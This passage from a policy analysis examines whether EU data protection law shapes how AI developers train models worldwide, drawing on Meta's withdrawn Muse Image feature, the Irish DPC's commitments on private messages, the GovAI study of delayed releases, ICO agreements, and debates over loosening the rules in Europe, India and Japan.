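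Anthropic's 2025 policy change shows why a uniform policy is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. The company had not trained on consumers' chats by default, but it then adopted a less protective policy for users everywhere. EU law may allow training with an opt-out, so the policy could be the most permissive one that Anthropic thought it could use in all its markets.

Settings and forms also protect different people. A user who switches off training on chats has some control over how the developer uses what they type. The person in Lyon has never opened an account and needs the developer to deal with a scraped page, which most of these changes do not help with.

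### Meta's withdrawal of an Instagram feature

In July 2026, Meta made a privacy change that apparently applied everywhere, though EU law does not seem to have caused it. Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July. One feature let people create images based on a public Instagram account by mentioning the account's name. Meta dropped that feature within days, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) dates the decision to 10 July. Both articles describe the withdrawal of the feature, not of Muse Image itself.

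Public Instagram accounts were available to Meta's Muse AI feature by default. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that users, the talent agency CAA and the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected. The Australian member of parliament Allegra Spender criticised the tool and opted out. Meta said the feature had "missed the mark, so it's no longer available" (quoted in *Meta muzzles Muse*, AdNews, 2026). The company mentioned no regional limit on the removal.

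Meta could easily have switched the feature off in only some countries. It presumably switched it off everywhere because the criticism came from its home market as well as from abroad. Public anger can therefore produce a worldwide change faster than a regulator can, but only if people can see what a company is doing. Anyone could type an account name into Muse Image and see the result, but few people would notice that a model had trained on a post about insulin.

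### The Irish statement on private messages

Several global technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, which they would obtain when users connected an AI agent to their email or messaging accounts. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* that the companies had given clear commitments not to do so. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, but no court has ruled on the point.

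The regulator did not name the companies or say where the commitments apply. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the commitments as covering training "in Europe". The wording is the outlet's, though it is a natural reading because the Irish authority supervises these companies for the EU and the EEA. Until a company publishes its terms, nobody outside these discussions can tell whether a user in Pune or Singapore has the same protection.

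A commitment limited to Europe would be awkward to carry out because Europeans exchange messages with people elsewhere. Suppose the person in Lyon emails a friend in Chicago about changing insulin pumps, and the friend connects an agent to their inbox. If the company excludes only European accounts, it can still train on the email. The regulator specifically raised the case of people who write to an agent's user without knowing the agent exists. To protect them, a company would have to exclude messages from anyone in Europe, wherever the inbox is. It might find it simpler to leave all private messages out of training, which is how a regional rule becomes a global one according to Bradford's theory.

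The commitments on sensitive data are less complete. Several companies have agreed not to use sensitive data for training, but discussions continue. The regulator told the other companies that they may use it only in full compliance with the GDPR. Meanwhile, the regulator encourages people to learn about each company's opt-out.

Much of the Irish Data Protection Commission's influence comes from voluntary talks with companies before they launch a product in Europe, a process described in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the regulator dealt with companies about some 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. A change made at this stage could apply worldwide if the company has only one design, or only in Europe if it adds a regional setting. Outsiders rarely learn which,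 because they never see the original plan.

### Delayed and missing releases

Companies can also respond to a strict law by launching later or not at all. The most systematic evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest shares, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

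The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law seemed to be the main regulatory obstacle, especially for training on personal data, and it affected images, audio and live video more than text. The UK has almost the same law as the EU but had fewer delays. The researchers attributed this difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance.

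These attributions are tentative because they rest on public sources, including the companies' own accounts of their decisions. CEPA, a US think tank, notes that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. A company that isn't ready to launch also has an incentive to blame the law. Google, for instance, launched its AI-generated search summaries in the US in May 2024 and then expanded them to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe. Companies that held products back cited the EU's competition and AI laws as well as the GDPR.

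GovAI measured when companies released models, not how many people or businesses used them. Markeviciute (2026) therefore overstates the study in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* by writing that it shows data protection rules are stalling AI adoption. The 11% also includes delays with other causes, and some delays were partial. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU 71 days late in 2024, but European developers could build on it from the first day.

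Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this may be due to clearer guidance or the companies' growing commercial incentives. The researchers now think US national security measures may be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation. They point to the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

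The other 89% of releases are more relevant to which law developers follow. Companies launched these models in the EU and the US at the same time, and there is little sign that they trained separate European versions. Release dates can't show whether the companies applied EU standards to their training data everywhere, which would fit a Brussels effect, or trained as they liked and accepted the legal risk in Europe.

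### What regulators and outsiders have verified

The UK regulator's work supports the second explanation at least in part. In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the changes include stricter checks on safeguards, and should make it clearer how companies use people's data and easier for people to exercise their rights. But the ICO also said that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised this with the government. This suggests that the largest developers do not already train to European standards everywhere.

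The announcement includes both completed and promised changes, and the ICO is still monitoring whether the companies make the promised ones. xAI is not among the ten companies because the ICO paused discussions with it after opening a formal investigation into Grok. In January, the ICO (2026) had also reported changes by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of these changes stopped the companies from using data until they could meet their legal obligations. The ICO estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and would benefit.

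Outsiders can check some of these changes. Anyone can see whether a form exists, and a researcher with accounts in several countries could test whether the form accepts requests from each. Checking whether a company left a person's posts out of training is much harder, because outside tests often do little better than guessing, as the experiments on membership inference showed. A regulator can inspect the company's records, but neither the Irish statement nor Stan's account of the ICO's work mentions tests of the trained models.

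There is better evidence for regional practice than for worldwide compliance. Anyone can see that Meta offers an objection form in France but not in Australia. When a company says it trains every model to the highest standard, only the company and perhaps a regulator can check the records.

### Pressure to loosen the law

Lawmakers also respond to what companies do. In Brussels, those who want to loosen the GDPR argue that strict rules leave Europe behind. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues more moderately that Europe's AI industry can catch up only if the rules are no stricter than necessary to protect privacy and other values, and that some fears about attacks on models are exaggerated. GovAI's researchers want policymakers to take delayed access into account, but they do not call for weaker rules.

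Surveys of companies give the argument some support. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of small European technology companies told The App Association, a trade group, that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small US companies. The gap is smaller than the headline suggests, and the question covered regulation in general, not just data protection.

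In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon opposes the proposed EU changes on competitiveness grounds. He argues that the new provisions on AI training would add legal uncertainty, which large companies can handle and small ones can't, and would mostly benefit dominant companies from outside Europe. He also cites the Commission's own estimate that all its simplification packages would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, about 0.07% of EU GDP. That figure leaves out gains from new products, so it doesn't show whether the changes are worthwhile. His point about who benefits is stronger, because the companies with the most user data to train on are American. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems shares the concern about large companies and has called the proposals a "land grab", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data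 ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

In Delhi, companies have presented India's exemption for self-published data as a way to attract investment. In April 2025, Sunil Abraham, a policy director at Meta, told a conference that the exemption, together with a provision of India's copyright law, could make India "perhaps the most friendly jurisdiction on the whole planet" for training models (Pandey, 2025, *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data*). This was conditional on a small change. Companies struggle to verify that people published their own data, so he wanted them to be able to test instead whether the data had been made public legally. The Indian internet association's proposal to exempt training on public data has a similar aim.

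Abraham's argument omits some limits on India's appeal as a loose jurisdiction. If the US developer moved its training to India, the GDPR would still cover the Lyon pages, and from May 2027 the developer would probably need consent under Indian law for all three copies. Indian law would be more favorable to the developer than Singapore's only for the originals. The copyright half of the argument is also contested. In the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, a lawyer advising the Delhi High Court argued that Indian law has no exception for text and data mining.

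Singh (2026) argues in *Consent That Was Never Asked* that India should use its position to ask more of AI developers, who need text in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other Indian languages, often mixed with English in one sentence. Such text is hard to produce artificially. Singh would keep the exemption but require large developers to publish summaries of their sources and let people register objections with the Data Protection Board. The heavier duties would not apply to non-commercial and academic projects.

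The proposal is sensible, but scarcity alone gives India less leverage than Singh suggests. A crawler abroad can already copy public posts in Tamil, and the Act does not apply to a foreign company that offers nothing in India. India's real bargaining power comes from its many users, whom few developers would want to give up. A large market is Bradford's first condition, and it could make a "Delhi effect" possible where Indian law is stricter.

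Japan has moved towards looser rules for AI, but not on every point. Its data protection law generally requires consent to collect sensitive data such as medical history, except data that the person made public. In June 2023, the Japanese regulator warned OpenAI not to collect such data for training without consent. In January 2026, the regulator proposed lifting the consent requirement for publicly available sensitive data when a company uses the data only to produce statistics, a category that includes some AI development. It also proposed financial penalties for serious violations, which the law had lacked.

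British ministers have put similar pressure on their regulator. In January 2026 they asked it for a plan to enable safe AI innovation, and in May the ICO (2026) set out its planned work for the next 12 months. It still demanded changes from the ten developers that autumn.

### Stricter guidance and joint action

While politicians discussed loosening the law, several regulators took a stricter position. The EDPB's draft on scraping, published in July 2026 during the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, gave developers no general exception for public pages. The Irish regulator's position on private messages is even stricter. Neither position fits a simple race to the bottom, although the European Parliament and the member states could still change the law both regulators apply.

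UK and EU guidance still mostly agree. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares the expectations the ICO published in October with the EDPB's drafts and finds that they differ mainly in practical detail, documentation requirements, and the treatment of sensitive data. A developer could probably meet most of the two regulators' demands with one set of procedures and keep separate legal assessments for sensitive data.

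Regulators have also sought agreement beyond Europe. In August 2023, twelve authorities, including those of the UK, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Mexico, issued a joint statement on scraping. They said personal information on public websites remains subject to data protection law in most places, and that social media companies must protect it from unlawful scraping. In October 2024, sixteen authorities signed a follow-up that also addressed using scraped data to train AI.

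Joint statements aren't binding and can't remove an exemption that a parliament has written into law. But they make it cheaper for a developer to adopt one procedure for many countries, because regulators that agree on what they expect will ask for similar records and safeguards. India had no regulator that could sign either statement. Singapore's regulator signed neither, and its own guidelines let developers train on open pages without consent.
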